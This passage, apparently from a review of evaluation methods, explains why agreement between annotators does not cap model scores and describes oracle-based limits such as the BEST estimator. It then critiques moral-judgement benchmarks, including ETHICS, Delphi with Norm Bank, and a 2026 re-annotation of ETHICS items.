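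Boguslav and Cohen argue that the 20 results are not noise, because agreement and system performance have a strong rank correlation among them (0.81). This is weak evidence, because choosing systems that beat agreement can itself produce a correlation. For example, if someone draws pairs of unrelated random numbers between 0 and 1 and keeps only the pairs in which the second is larger, the remaining pairs have a correlation of 0.5. Their search also can't measure how often models beat agreement, since they were looking for cases in which it happened.

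Simulations avoid these problems because the researcher decides how the annotators behave. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, gave each item a number *x*, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and had two simulated annotators say yes with probability 1 / (1 + e^−*x*). Each annotator labelled half of 1,000 training items, and both labelled the same 100 test items. The researchers trained a simple classifier, a logistic regression, on the combined training labels. They then scored it against each annotator's test labels, averaged the two scores, and repeated the simulation 100 times.

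| | Between the annotators | Between the model and the annotators |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.16 | 0.35 |

These results are close to what the inequality predicts. Averaging each side over all values of *x* gives kappas of about 0.17 for the annotators and 0.35 for a model that always picks the likelier answer. The simulation therefore adds little to the proof in this simple case, and Richie and colleagues write that their results may seem obvious. They ran it because the belief had persisted despite earlier counterexamples.

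The belief that agreement between annotators limits a model's score can lead to unnecessary work. Richie and colleagues describe a 2015 project in which researchers thought that models had reached the ceiling on existing tests of word similarity, because the models' scores equalled the agreement between annotators. The researchers collected a new dataset partly for that reason, although the old ones could still have separated better models from worse ones.

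### When a model falls below agreement

Most models in the literature that Boguslav and Cohen searched scored below the agreement between annotators. This is consistent with the inequality, which describes a model that always gives the more popular answer.

Suppose instead that a model picks the popular answer with probability *s*. If a share *p* of people give that answer, the model matches a random annotator with probability *ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*). When people lean one way, this is higher than the agreement between two people only if *s* is larger than *p*. For the action that 70% of people condemn, two people agree 58% of the time. A model that picks the popular answer 60% of the time matches a random annotator 54% of the time. If it picks the popular answer 70% of the time, it matches 58% of the time, just as another annotator would.

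This condition is much harder to meet on clear-cut texts. If 98% of people condemn an action, a model has to pick the popular answer more than 98% of the time to beat the agreement between annotators. A few misreadings of obvious cases can therefore put a model below that agreement, even if it does well on controversial ones.

Richie and colleagues explored such conditions in a second set of simulations, varying how consistent the annotators were and how far apart their thresholds for saying yes were. They also gave each item a second property that affected the annotators' answers but was hidden from the model. In half the settings, the model chose its answers partly at random instead of always giving the more likely one.

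The model's average F1 was higher than the agreement between annotators in 46 of the 54 combinations. In seven of the other eight, the model answered partly at random and lacked information that the annotators used. In the eighth, it gave its best answer every time, but the annotators were highly consistent, had identical thresholds, and relied on the hidden property half as much as on the visible one. The model also scored higher than agreement in the setting that Richie and colleagues consider realistic. In that setting, the kappa between annotators was 0.61, their thresholds differed slightly, and the hidden property had a quarter of the weight of the visible one.

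When one annotator has a lower threshold for saying yes than another, they agree less often. A model trained on both learns a threshold between theirs, so it is closer to each of them than they are to each other. Something similar could happen with moral values if one annotator marks loyalty at the slightest hint and another marks it only for explicit appeals.

The 46 wins are weak evidence of how often real models beat annotator agreement, because Richie and colleagues chose the weight of the hidden property so that both outcomes would occur. A real model reading a long story about a family quarrel may miss far more of what matters to people than their simulated model did.

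### The limit that agreement does set

Agreement between annotators does restrict how well a model can do, but the limit is higher than agreement itself. For a yes-or-no label, let *m* be the share of people who give the more popular answer and *A* the chance that two people agree. Then *A* = *m*² + (1 − *m*)², which rearranges to

2*m* − 1 = √(2*A* − 1)

PABAK is twice the raw agreement minus one. For a single item, the best possible PABAK between a model and a random annotator equals the square root of the PABAK between two annotators. Over a whole dataset, the best possible PABAK is at most the square root of the PABAK between annotators, because an average of square roots can't exceed the square root of the average.

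If annotators agree on 80% of texts, for example, their PABAK is 0.60 and its square root is 0.77, so the best possible model would match a random annotator on between 80% and 89% of texts. At 90% agreement, the range is 90% to 95%. The limit is near the bottom of the range if annotators split evenly on a few texts and are unanimous on the rest, and near the top if a small minority dissents on every text. The formula assumes that annotators are drawn independently from one large population and that the agreement figure is accurate.

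Researchers use a similar square root when comparing numerical ratings. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) describes a model that predicts how safe places look to pedestrians. Individual ratings had a reliability of only 0.138, where 1 is perfect. Averaging several ratings per image gave more reliable scores, and the square root of their reliability raised the estimated limit on the model's correlation with people to 0.737. The model's correlation was 0.262, about 35% of that limit. It would have appeared to be well above the limit if the researchers had used the single-rating reliability of 0.138 instead.

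The square root also helps explain why low agreement usually goes with low scores. As people's answers get closer to an even split, the best possible score against one of them falls towards 50%. In the first simulation by Richie and colleagues, agreement and model performance correlated at 0.48 across runs. Boguslav and Cohen found a rank correlation of 0.51 when they pooled systems that scored above and below agreement.

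The pattern also appears in models that predict individual annotators. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that models were worse at predicting annotators who disagreed more with others in the same dataset. On average, normalised squared error was more than 0.02 higher for each standard deviation increase in disagreement. Agreement was a far better predictor of model performance than the amount of training data from each annotator, which the researchers had expected to matter more.

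High agreement between annotators does not guarantee a high score, though. In the sample that Boguslav and Cohen collected, the systems that scored below annotator agreement had a median score of only 0.59. The median agreement for those systems was 0.76, about the same as for the systems that scored above agreement.

### The oracle as a target

An oracle's score is a better target than agreement. The oracle is an imagined classifier that is given the share of people who would choose each label for each text. It is not given the votes of the dataset's particular annotators, so it still makes errors whenever people disagree. Lourie and colleagues compare it to combining the judgements of infinitely many people. The oracle predicts the shares if the score is cross-entropy, or the most likely label if the score needs a single label. Predicting the most likely label maximises accuracy but, as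 Lourie and colleagues acknowledge, not necessarily F1.

Nobody can observe these shares directly, but they can be estimated from the annotators' votes. For yes-or-no labels, the oracle's error on a text is the smaller of the two shares, and *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) estimates the lowest possible error by averaging that number over all texts. This works well if the estimated shares are accurate.

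Estimating an oracle's error from the share of annotators in the minority makes the task look easier than it is when there are few annotators. Suppose 70% of people condemn an action. An oracle that always gives the majority judgement has a true error of 30%. Three annotators would be unanimous 37% of the time, giving an estimated error of zero, and would otherwise split two to one, giving an estimate of 33%. The average estimate is 21%, so the oracle's accuracy appears to be 79% instead of 70%. With five annotators, it appears to be 75%. Most of the news passages in the eMFD data have a single annotator, so the method is useless for them because the estimated accuracy is always 100%.

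Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, proved that the bias is always in this direction. It shrinks quickly with more labels if most people agree on a text, but slowly if they are almost evenly split. On an easy image task with about 50 labels per image, they could guarantee a bias below 0.003. Moral datasets usually have three to ten labels per text, and more of their texts are likely to divide annotators.

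### How the BEST estimator works

Lourie and colleagues built an estimator for this problem and called its result the BEST (Bayesian Estimated Score Terminus) performance. The estimator uses the whole dataset to estimate how reliable a small number of votes on one text are.

The method treats the vote counts for each text as a draw from a multinomial distribution, which gives the probability of every possible tally if each person votes independently and chooses each label with a fixed probability. These label probabilities are the unknown shares that the oracle would know.

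The shares differ from text to text, and the method models this variation with a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter, α, for each label. Small parameters mean that annotators are nearly unanimous on most texts, while large ones mean that the shares are similar from text to text. The method picks the parameters that make the observed tallies across all texts most probable, then uses the fitted distribution as the prior, the starting assumption about any single text.

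Updating the prior with a text's votes gives another Dirichlet distribution, whose parameters are the old ones plus the vote counts. Suppose there are two labels and both prior parameters are 1. A text with three votes for "wrong" and none against gets parameters of 4 and 1, so the expected share for "wrong" is 4/5, or 0.80. After 30 unanimous votes for "wrong", it would be 31/32, or 0.97. The raw share of votes for "wrong" would be 1 in both cases.

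Finally, the method draws a possible set of shares for each text from that text's updated distribution, treats them as the oracle's predictions, and scores them against the actual votes. It repeats this 2,000 to 10,000 times and averages the scores. In the example, the oracle would predict "wrong" in 94% of the draws for the text with three unanimous votes, but in only 69% for a text with a vote of two to one. The estimate therefore allows for the chance that most of a small panel chose the less popular answer.

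The last step works with almost any score, including macro F1 and cross-entropy against the soft label.

Lourie and colleagues checked the estimator on simulated data, where they knew the oracle's real score. The table gives the relative errors.

| Simulated data | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resembles the Scruples anecdotes | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Three annotators per text | 1.1% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
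| Shares come from a mixture of Dirichlet distributions | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

These errors are small, even in the last row, where the assumption about the prior is false. But the method also assumes that votes don't influence each other, and none of the simulations tested what happens when they do. Reddit users can read other comments before they vote. Lourie and colleagues counted only direct replies to the post, and the website displays the comments below the reply box, which may reduce this influence a little. If some users still followed the majority, the tallies would be more lopsided than independent votes, and the estimated oracle would be too good, so models would look further from the limit than they are.

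The method also assumes that the number of votes on a text is unrelated to what people think of it. That is doubtful on a forum where outrageous stories may attract more comments, though it is hard to say how much this matters.

Estimating the lowest possible error from annotators' votes also assumes that all the votes come from one population that judges under the same conditions. Ushio and colleagues describe a set of small photographs for which this assumption failed. The original labels came from the search terms used to find the full-size pictures online, and people then only filtered out mislabelled ones. The people who voted had to choose a label from the shrunken picture alone, which is harder and made their votes less certain. The lowest possible error estimated from those votes was higher than the error a model made on the original labels, so the model seemed to beat the theoretical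 limit.

The population might consist of groups with stable, differing moral views. If the 30% who excuse the action are always the same people, a model given each annotator's identity could be right every time, while the oracle would be right 70% of the time. The oracle's score is a limit only for models given the text and no information about the annotator.

### Can a model be right more often than people?

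The oracle predicts what people say, whereas Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, asked whether a model can be correct more often than the average annotator when nobody knows the correct labels. They proved two bounds that can be calculated from the annotators' labels and the model's predictions alone.

The annotators' average accuracy can't exceed the square root of their average agreement, where the average includes each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves. The proof assumes that one annotator being correct doesn't make another less likely to be correct. The probability that both are correct is then at least the product of their accuracies, and two annotators agree at least as often as both are correct. Average agreement over all pairs is therefore at least the average of these products, which equals the square of the average accuracy.

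A model's rate of agreement with the majority label is a lower bound on its accuracy, provided that when the majority is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the correct label as any particular wrong one. If this lower bound is above the upper bound on the annotators' average accuracy, the model is more accurate than the average annotator.

Xu and colleagues applied this method to a task in which five annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. People's accuracy was at most 90%, and a 2020 model agreed with the reference labels 92% of the time. On sentiment with five classes, the best model scored 59%, below the human bound of 66% to 79%, so the method couldn't certify that it outperformed people.

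With two labels, the assumption about the model means that the model must be right at least half the time when the majority is wrong. This is a serious problem for moral labels, because a model fine-tuned to reproduce people's judgements will probably reproduce their mistakes too, and its agreement with those mistakes would count as evidence of its accuracy.

Resnick and colleagues illustrate the problem with a numerical example in which two models get the same score, although one is more accurate. Suppose 90% of the human labels are correct. A model that is always correct matches 90% of them. A model that copies every human error and makes as many of its own on other items also matches 90%, but it is correct only 80% of the time.

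The bounds are more useful if "correct" means the answer that most people in the population would give. The majority of a small panel can miss that answer by chance, and this should not affect a model's answers on texts it hasn't seen. For the action that 70% of people condemn, the upper bound for the average person is √0.58, or 76%, if the pool of annotators is large. The model that always says yes matches the majority of five 84% of the time, which is above the bound. This shows only that the model predicts public opinion better than a single member of the public does by giving their own view.

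### How precisely researchers can estimate the limit

*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) tests how much the estimated limit depends on the method. Its main dataset, GoEmotions, has about 3.4 annotators per text, close to the number in the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus. Estimating label shares from so few votes is therefore similarly difficult in both datasets, but the limits for emotion labels won't carry over to moral labels.

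With the emotions grouped into seven classes, a fine-tuned classifier disagreed with a randomly chosen annotator 38.8% of the time. Estimating the lowest possible error from raw vote shares gives 25.8%, which would leave room for improvement. Using an estimator designed for small samples gives 39.1%, which would mean the classifier had already reached the limit. Some disagreement may also come from annotators' slips, which another group might not repeat. After correcting for this as well, Inoshita found that anywhere from 38% to 103% of the classifier's error could be unavoidable.

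A share above 100% is impossible if the limit is correct. Inoshita treats such a result as a sign of a problem with the estimate or the data, not of superhuman performance. The study also split each text's annotators into two groups, using one to estimate the limit and the other to score the classifier, so that the limit was not tested on the votes that produced it. The only claim that held up under all the checks was that at least about 33% of the classifier's error on GoEmotions was unavoidable. The estimates for offensive language and irony also varied with the method.

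BEST calls for some caution because it uses a single Dirichlet distribution as its prior, and Inoshita found that a single one could not describe a mixture of nearly unanimous and divided texts. Inoshita combined several instead. The choice of prior probably matters less for the Scruples anecdotes, where half the stories have at least eight votes, than for tweets with three or four labels each. On those tweets, a model's score could appear to be at the limit under one reasonable estimator and far below it under another.

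## Verdicts on short descriptions of actions

Hendrycks and colleagues built ETHICS from scenarios on which people agree. Delphi is a much larger model trained on 1.7 million judgements of everyday behaviour. In both projects the best fine-tuned model scores above 90% on ordinary test items, but neither project reports how often another person would choose the reference label for the same items. A 2026 re-annotation of 500 ETHICS items comes closest to measuring this.

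### Building ETHICS

ETHICS has a commonsense part and four parts based on theories from moral philosophy. In every part, crowd workers checked labels that other workers had proposed.

| Part | Question for the model | Condition for keeping an item |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | Did the narrator do something clearly wrong? | 4 of 5 workers agree (short scenarios) |
| Justice | Is this a reasonable ground for treating someone differently, or a reasonable claim about what someone deserves? | 4 of 5 workers agree |
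| Deontology | Is this a reasonable excuse for refusing a request, or a reasonable duty for someone in this role? | 4 of 5 workers agree |
| Virtue | Does the character show this trait? | All 3 workers agree |
| Utilitarianism | Which scenario is more pleasant for the person in it? | Most of 7 workers agree with the ranking |

Workers had to pass a qualification test before they could write scenarios. For the commonsense part, they wrote pairs of similar scenarios in which the narrator does something clearly wrong in only one. The virtue part also uses pairs, such as one in which Eric sees a man running for the elevator and either holds the door or presses the button to close it. A model that has only learned which topics sound bad can't tell the scenarios in a pair apart.

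Hendrycks and colleagues avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment. The labels also apply only to ordinary circumstances, so "I broke into a building" is labelled wrong even though a firefighter might have a good reason to do it.

### The effect of leaving out disputed items

Discarding disputed items raises both the agreement between annotators and the model's score. If 70% of people condemn an action, five workers would split at least four to one on it 56% of the time, so the commonsense rule would keep it that often. If 95% of people condemn it, the rule would keep it 98% of the time. The finished dataset therefore contains fewer disputed actions than the workers originally wrote.

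The rule removes every panel that split three to two, so the disputed actions that remain also look less disputed than they are. The table shows the effect on the 70% action.

| | All panels of five | Panels that pass the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Two workers on the panel agree | 58% | 72% |
| A model that always says "wrong" matches the majority | 84% | 94% |
| One more person matches the majority | 63% | 68% |

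Public opinion is the same in both columns, and two new annotators would still agree only 58% of the time. Selecting cases where the panel agreed raises the model's score by ten points and a new annotator's by five. A high score on ETHICS therefore reflects performance on cases that most people find clear, plus some unclear cases where the panel happened to agree.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tested whether models could recognise unclear cases. They collected about 1,000 longer stories on which Reddit users were split almost evenly, and checked whether BERT and two of its variants, RoBERTa and ALBERT, were less confident about these than about cases with agreed verdicts. The AUC was 0.69 for RoBERTa-large, 0.58 for BERT-large and 0.56 for ALBERT-xxlarge, where guessing gives 0.50. The models did poorly, which is unsurprising because fine-tuning on agreed items gave them no examples of disputed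 ones.

### Ordinary and hard test items

ETHICS has an ordinary test set and a hard one. To make the hard one, Hendrycks and colleagues trained compressed versions of BERT and RoBERTa on four fifths of the candidate items and tested them on the rest. They did this with five different splits, so that every item had a loss from both models, and put the items with the highest average loss in the hard set. The ordinary test set is a sample of the remaining items, after a further check for agreement.

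The results below are percentages from 2020, with the ordinary set first and the hard set second. GPT-3 was prompted with examples. The word-averaging model is a baseline that ignores word order.

| Model | Commonsense | Utilitarianism | Justice | Deontology | Virtue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0 / 50.0 | 50.0 / 50.0 | 6.3 / 6.3 | 6.3 / 6.3 | 8.2 / 8.2 |
| Word averaging | 62.9 / 44.0 | 67.9 / 42.6 | 10.3 / 6.6 | 18.2 / 9.7 | 8.5 / 8.1 |
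| GPT-3 | 73.3 / 66.0 | 73.7 / 64.8 | 15.2 / 11.9 | 15.9 / 9.5 | 18.2 / 9.5 |
| BERT-base | 86.5 / 48.7 | 73.4 / 44.9 | 26.0 / 7.6 | 38.8 / 10.3 | 33.1 / 8.6 |
| BERT-large | 88.5 / 51.1 | 74.6 / 49.1 | 32.7 / 11.3 | 44.2 / 13.6 | 40.6 / 13.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.4 / 63.4 | 79.5 / 62.9 | 56.7 / 38.0 | 60.3 / 30.8 | 53.0 / 25.5 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 85.1 / 59.0 | 81.9 / 67.4 | 59.9 / 38.2 | 64.1 / 37.2 | 64.1 / 37.8 |

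Scores in the last three columns are much lower because a model gets credit there only if it classifies every item in a group of related items correctly. Justice and deontology groups have four items, so someone flipping a coin would get a whole group right 6.3% of the time. A virtue group has five traits, one of which fits the character. Someone who says "yes" at random a fifth of the time would get the whole group right with probability 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or 8.2%.

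Items in the hard set were hard for the two small models used to filter it, but people found them fairly clear, since they also passed the agreement rule. On the commonsense part, BERT-base falls from 86.5% on the ordinary items to 48.7% on the hard ones, slightly worse than guessing, probably because one of the filtering models was a compressed BERT that made the same mistakes. GPT-3, which was not used in the filtering, loses only seven points. It scores higher than every fine-tuned model on the hard commonsense items, though far lower on the ordinary ones.

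Wrong labels may add to the drop. A good model tends to have a high loss on items that the workers mislabelled, so the filter tends to select them. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the extra check for agreement only for the ordinary set. The ordinary set lacks the items that small models found hardest, so scores on it tend to be too high.

The paper's closest figure to a human score is the 93.9% match with workers in India. RoBERTa-large's 90.4% is slightly lower, but it covers long stories as well as short scenarios. The Indian figure also comes from a majority vote, which removes many individual mistakes, so a single person might score above or below the model.

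BERT-base makes some errors that a person would be unlikely to make. It gave a 37% probability of wrongdoing when the narrator "advised" a woman to be sterilised to improve the gene pool, and 63% when the narrator "commanded" her. The change of verb has at least some moral relevance, but replacing the name Lauren with Ruth in the "advised" version also reversed the verdict, lowering the probability from 55% to 46%.

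### Ethic-BERT and a mismatch in scoring

Mahadi, Safwan and colleagues (2025), in *Ethic-BERT*, fine-tuned BERT-base again on four of the five parts, leaving out utilitarianism. They changed the learning rate and other settings, cleaned the text, and held back a fifth of the training data for validation. They report an average of 82.32% on the ordinary test sets, compared with 46.1% for the original BERT-base and 68.3% for ALBERT-xxlarge.

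Most of that gap comes from comparing two different scores. Mahadi and colleagues compare the share of individual items that Ethic-BERT classified correctly with the original scores, which give the share of groups with every item correct. Their 78.22% on justice corresponds to 2,115 of 2,704 items, but not to any whole number of the 676 groups. If errors on the four items in a group were independent, 78.22% per item would mean about 37% of groups fully correct. That would still be better than BERT-base's 26.0%, but far less than three times as high. The independence assumption is rough, since the items in a group resemble each other.

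On the virtue items, a program that rejected every trait would get 80% of items right but no group entirely right. Ethic-BERT scores 83.40% on the ordinary virtue items and 75.44% on the hard ones, where it does worse than that program. Its AUC on the hard items is 0.80, which suggests that it learned something about which traits fit but used a poor threshold for accepting them.

Only the commonsense scores are directly comparable, because both papers score that part item by item:

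| | Ordinary set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, 2020 | 86.5% | 48.7% |
| Ethic-BERT, 2025 | 86.46% | 50.00% |

So on the one part where the comparison is fair, the newer recipe made almost no difference.

### Delphi and Norm Bank

Delphi has about 100 times as many weights as BERT-base. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues built it from T5, a Google language model with 11 billion weights, and described the process in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025). They started from UNICORN, a version of T5 that some of them had earlier helped to fine-tune on common-sense questions, because moral judgements often depend on facts about the world. For instance, to judge whether a child may touch an electric socket with a coin, a model needs to connect sockets with electric shocks. They then fine-tuned UNICORN on Norm Bank.

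Norm Bank's 1.7 million examples come from fewer than 1.7 million separate human decisions. About 1.5 million derive from Social Chemistry, a collection of rules of thumb about everyday behaviour. Jiang and colleagues produced several examples from the same material by rewriting it. For instance, they used the rule that it is kind to protect the feelings of others to make two statements, one saying that this is kind, which the model should accept, and one saying that it is rude, which the model should reject. They also combined actions with different amounts of context, turned statements into questions and varied spelling and punctuation. The rewriting probably makes the model less sensitive to wording, but it adds no new moral opinions.

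Delphi gives a short answer, such as "it's rude", and classifies the action as good, bad or discretionary (up to the individual). Its main reported result is 92.8% accuracy on examples held out from training.

| Model | Examples in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi, fine-tuned | – | 92.8% |
| GPT-3 | Yes | 82.8% |
| GPT-4 | No | 79.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | No | 79.4% |
| GPT-3 | No | 60.2% |

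Jiang and colleagues' description of their evaluation suggests that the 92.8% is the share of Delphi's answers that crowd workers judged plausible, although their introduction presents it as the rate at which Delphi's predictions match crowd workers' labels. Three workers judged each of 1,000 answers, and the majority decided. Approval of an answer is weaker evidence than an independent match, because a worker who would have called an action "fine" might still accept "it's rude" as plausible.

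The difference may not matter much here. In a separate experiment that varied the amount of training data, Delphi reached 93.2% accuracy when trained on the full set, apparently measured by automatic comparison with the stored labels. But automatic scoring is also lenient, because the two-class version counts "good" and "discretionary" as the same answer. Jiang and colleagues merged them because the boundary between them is often unclear.

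Jiang and colleagues compare Delphi with other models but not with a second group of people judging the same 1,000 items, so these scores have no human baseline. The 92.8% could be better or worse than a typical person would score, depending on how many of the items are controversial.

The gap of 13 points between Delphi and GPT-4 is also hard to interpret, because GPT-4 was given no examples from Norm Bank. GPT-3 gained more than 22 points from examples in its prompt, which put it ahead of GPT-4. Delphi reached 86.9% with 0.1% of the training data, or somewhat under 2,000 examples. Both results suggest that a little exposure to Norm Bank's labels and phrasing raises scores a lot. Jiang and colleagues conclude that general training and alignment don't fully equip a language model to predict human moral judgement. This is reasonable for the models they tested, but GPT-4 dates from 2023, so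 the result is weak evidence about later models.

### Newly written situations

Because the held-out examples come from the same sources as the training data, Jiang and colleagues also wrote 259 new situations by adding context to simple actions. Delphi classifies ignoring a phone call as rude, but ignoring the boss's call during a meeting as okay. It also classifies mowing the lawn late at night as rude, but not if you live in the middle of nowhere.

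Delphi's accuracy on these was 16.1 percentage points higher than GPT-3's. When the added context made people judge an action more or less favourably, Delphi's judgement moved in the same direction every time, and by the same amount in 74.5% of cases. The match in direction is better evidence of generalisation than the 92.8%, because a model can't get the direction right by judging the basic action alone. The test is small, though, and Delphi's developers wrote it. Members of the public, who sent the online demo more than four million queries, soon found failures the developers hadn't anticipated.

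### Whose judgements Delphi predicts

The labels in Norm Bank come mainly from educated, white crowd workers in the United States. Jiang and colleagues had no access to the original annotators, so they relied on what the source papers reported about them. They also did not collect demographic information about the workers who rated Delphi's 1,000 answers. If those raters resembled the annotators, as seems likely for workers on the same platform, the 92.8% mostly measures how plausible Delphi's answers seem to people like those who labelled its training data.

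In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) tested whether Delphi's answers reflect the views of the annotators. They describe them as generally young, white and college-educated, with low to middle incomes. For some of the source datasets, they could establish only that the annotators worked on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, whose workers lean liberal.

Fraser and colleagues adapted three psychological questionnaires into statements that Delphi could judge. They wrote ten versions of many of the questions, because small changes in wording can change Delphi's answer. On the moral foundations questionnaire, Delphi scored highest on care and fairness and lowest on loyalty. On another scale, it scored higher on personal autonomy than on religion or community. Its answers also agreed with every statement that all people's welfare counts equally, and with none that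 justified harming someone for the greater good. In earlier surveys, young, liberal, educated Americans had broadly the same profile.

That is a good circumstantial case, but Fraser and colleagues compared Delphi with published group averages, not with the annotators themselves. One of their predictions also failed. People whose morality centres on autonomy tend to tolerate disgusting but harmless acts, such as a family eating its dog after a car has killed it, but Delphi gave negative verdicts on all five stories of this kind.

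Another test compared Delphi with people on 16 breaches of convention, such as a man putting ketchup all over his Caesar salad. A group of 330 adults had rated these breaches 0.2 on average on a scale of wrongness from 0 to 4. Delphi called 11 of them wrong and none discretionary. It clearly failed to predict people's judgements, and a test set drawn from Norm Bank might not reveal this failure.

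Jiang and colleagues deliberately included both morals and manners in Norm Bank because some moral psychologists argue that no coherent line separates the two. This explains why Delphi gives a verdict about salad, but not why that verdict differs so much from the 330 adults' judgement.

A deeper objection is that one label cannot represent everybody's judgement. An early version of Delphi answered "it's murder" to "aborting a baby", and a later one answered "it's acceptable". Fraser and colleagues note that in a 2021 poll, 59% of Americans thought abortion should be legal in all or most cases and 39% thought it should be illegal in all or most. Legality and morality are separate questions, but either answer misrepresents a large part of the population. Fraser and colleagues suspect that averaging the annotations hid such differences. They also cite Talat and colleagues, who argue that an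 average of moral judgements is not inherently correct.

Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi describes judgements and does not certify them. They say they release Norm Bank without necessarily endorsing its contents, and that Delphi isn't ready to serve as an authority on how to behave. Their claims have become narrower. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), Jiang, Hwang and colleagues wrote of teaching machines "moral sense", while in the abstract of the 2025 article they say that Delphi predicts the judgements of US participants. The newer description fits the data better, although "US participants" still covers a much more varied group than the annotators.

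### Bias and cultural range

To measure bias in Delphi, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 statements of human rights with 213 social identities, giving 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". They counted any answer that denied someone a right as an error. Delphi made errors in 1.3% of cases. The rate was 6.07% for identities related to wealth and class, and zero for gender and sexual orientation.

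These figures are ambiguous because "have the right" can be read as a claim about how the world is, and some groups are in fact denied their rights. Changing the wording to "should have the right" reduced errors to 0.2%. The 0.2% figure is probably closer to measuring what most people would mean by bias.

They responded by training a second version, Delphi+, with corrected answers to about 78,000 queries that people had sent to the demo, many of them about gender, race and other identities. Errors fell to 0.7% with the original wording and 0.1% with "should". The added data clearly helped on this test, but the test covers only explicit statements about rights, so it can't show whether a model that affirms everyone's rights still judges the same behaviour more harshly in some groups.

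Delphi has learned some cultural differences but misses others. It predicts that greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek is normal in France and rude in Vietnam, but it classifies eating with the left hand in India as normal, when many people there consider it unclean. Jiang and colleagues accept this criticism and call for data from a wider, ideally worldwide, population. Until such data exist, Delphi's accuracy is weak evidence of how well it would predict judgements outside the United States.

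### New annotators for 500 ETHICS items

In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) provide the human figures that the older studies lack. They chose 100 items from each part of ETHICS and dropped items that a reader could solve from surface wording or factual plausibility alone. Three annotators, from a pool of five with a broadly Central European background, labelled each item. The researchers then gave the same task to several prompted models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, three leading models from 2025.

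| | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Between people | 0.881 | 0.755 (Fleiss') |
| Between each leading model and the human majority | 0.883 to 0.889 | 0.849 to 0.857 (Cohen's) |
| Between the leading models | 0.912 | 0.815 (Fleiss') |

The models' raw agreement with the majority is almost the same as people's agreement with each other, yet the kappa is about 0.1 higher. The two kappas must therefore assume different levels of chance agreement. Rearranging the kappa formula gives

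*P*ₑ = (*P*ₒ − κ) / (1 − κ)

This is (0.881 − 0.755) / 0.245, or about 0.51, for people and (0.889 − 0.857) / 0.143, or about 0.22, for the best model. A question with two possible answers usually has a chance level of around one half. The lower figure might arise if the calculation pooled the labels from all five parts, so that a guesser could answer "option A" to a question about whether an act was wrong.

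Whatever the cause, the models' kappas are not comparable with the kappa between people. If the chance level were 0.51 for both, the models' kappas would be about 0.76 to 0.77, close to the 0.755 between people. Almost all of the models' apparent advantage therefore comes from how kappa corrects for chance.

Even the raw figures are not directly comparable, because a majority label is easier to match than one person's label. For a fairer comparison, suppose that annotators are drawn independently from one large population. If that population is unanimous on some items and evenly split on the rest, an agreement of 0.881 means that one more person would match the majority of three annotators on 88.1% of items. If instead about 6% of people dissent on every item, the figure would be 92.6%. The leading models score 88.3% to 88.9%, near the bottom of this range, so they do about as well as another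 annotator would, or slightly worse.

This estimate depends on only five annotators and on items the researchers selected by hand. It also combines all five parts, and the models' results varied between them. The three leading models matched the majority on 91% to 94% of commonsense items but on only 82% to 88% of justice items. In one justice item, a seller says he deserves good publicity from a customer because he sold him a nice truck. All the annotators found this reasonable, but the leading models classified it as unreasonable. People from another country might well have judged it unreasonable too.

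The original test scores don't show how the fine-tuned models would compare on these 500 items, because the original tests used different labels and less selectively chosen items. Machidon and colleagues tested only prompted models.

### Matching verdicts and matching reasons

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate language models on moral questions. They object that matching people's verdicts is a weak test of moral competence, because a model might reach the usual verdict for a poor reason and then fail when circumstances change.

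Machidon and colleagues tried to test the reasons behind verdicts directly. When annotators judged a commonsense action wrong, they ticked one or more of ten principles, such as avoiding harm, telling the truth or keeping promises. The models used the same list. The researchers measured the overlap between two answers by dividing the number of principles ticked in both by the number ticked in at least one. If one annotator ticks only harm and another ticks harm and respect, the overlap is 0.5.

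| Stated reasons | Between people | Between leading models | Between people and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense: principles | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.350 |
| Deontology: principles | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.235 |
| Deontology: status of the excuse | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.537 |
| Justice: type of reason | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.648 |

The last two rows give the share of pairs that chose the same option, since only one answer was allowed.

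In every row, models overlap with people less than people overlap with each other. For commonsense principles, the difference is only 0.07, and people's overlap with each other is low, at 0.420. Two annotators who both call an act wrong often disagree about why. The last column pools the leading models with weaker open ones, so the best models may overlap with people more than that column shows.

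Models seem to treat excuses differently from human annotators. In one deontology item, someone asks a driver whether he is supposed to pay at the toll booth, and he says no because he stole the car. Everyone rejects the excuse, but two of the three annotators called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model called it morally wrong. The models seem to react more to the theft than to the question about the toll. The same pattern holds across the deontology items, where annotators chose "irrelevant" most often, at 37.9%, whereas the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time.

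This partly supports the objection of Snoswell and colleagues. Machidon and colleagues caution that the reason a model gives may not be what produced its verdict. The same is true of people, who may tick a principle only after making up their minds. Comparing ticked boxes therefore shows how people and models justify their verdicts, but not how they reach them.

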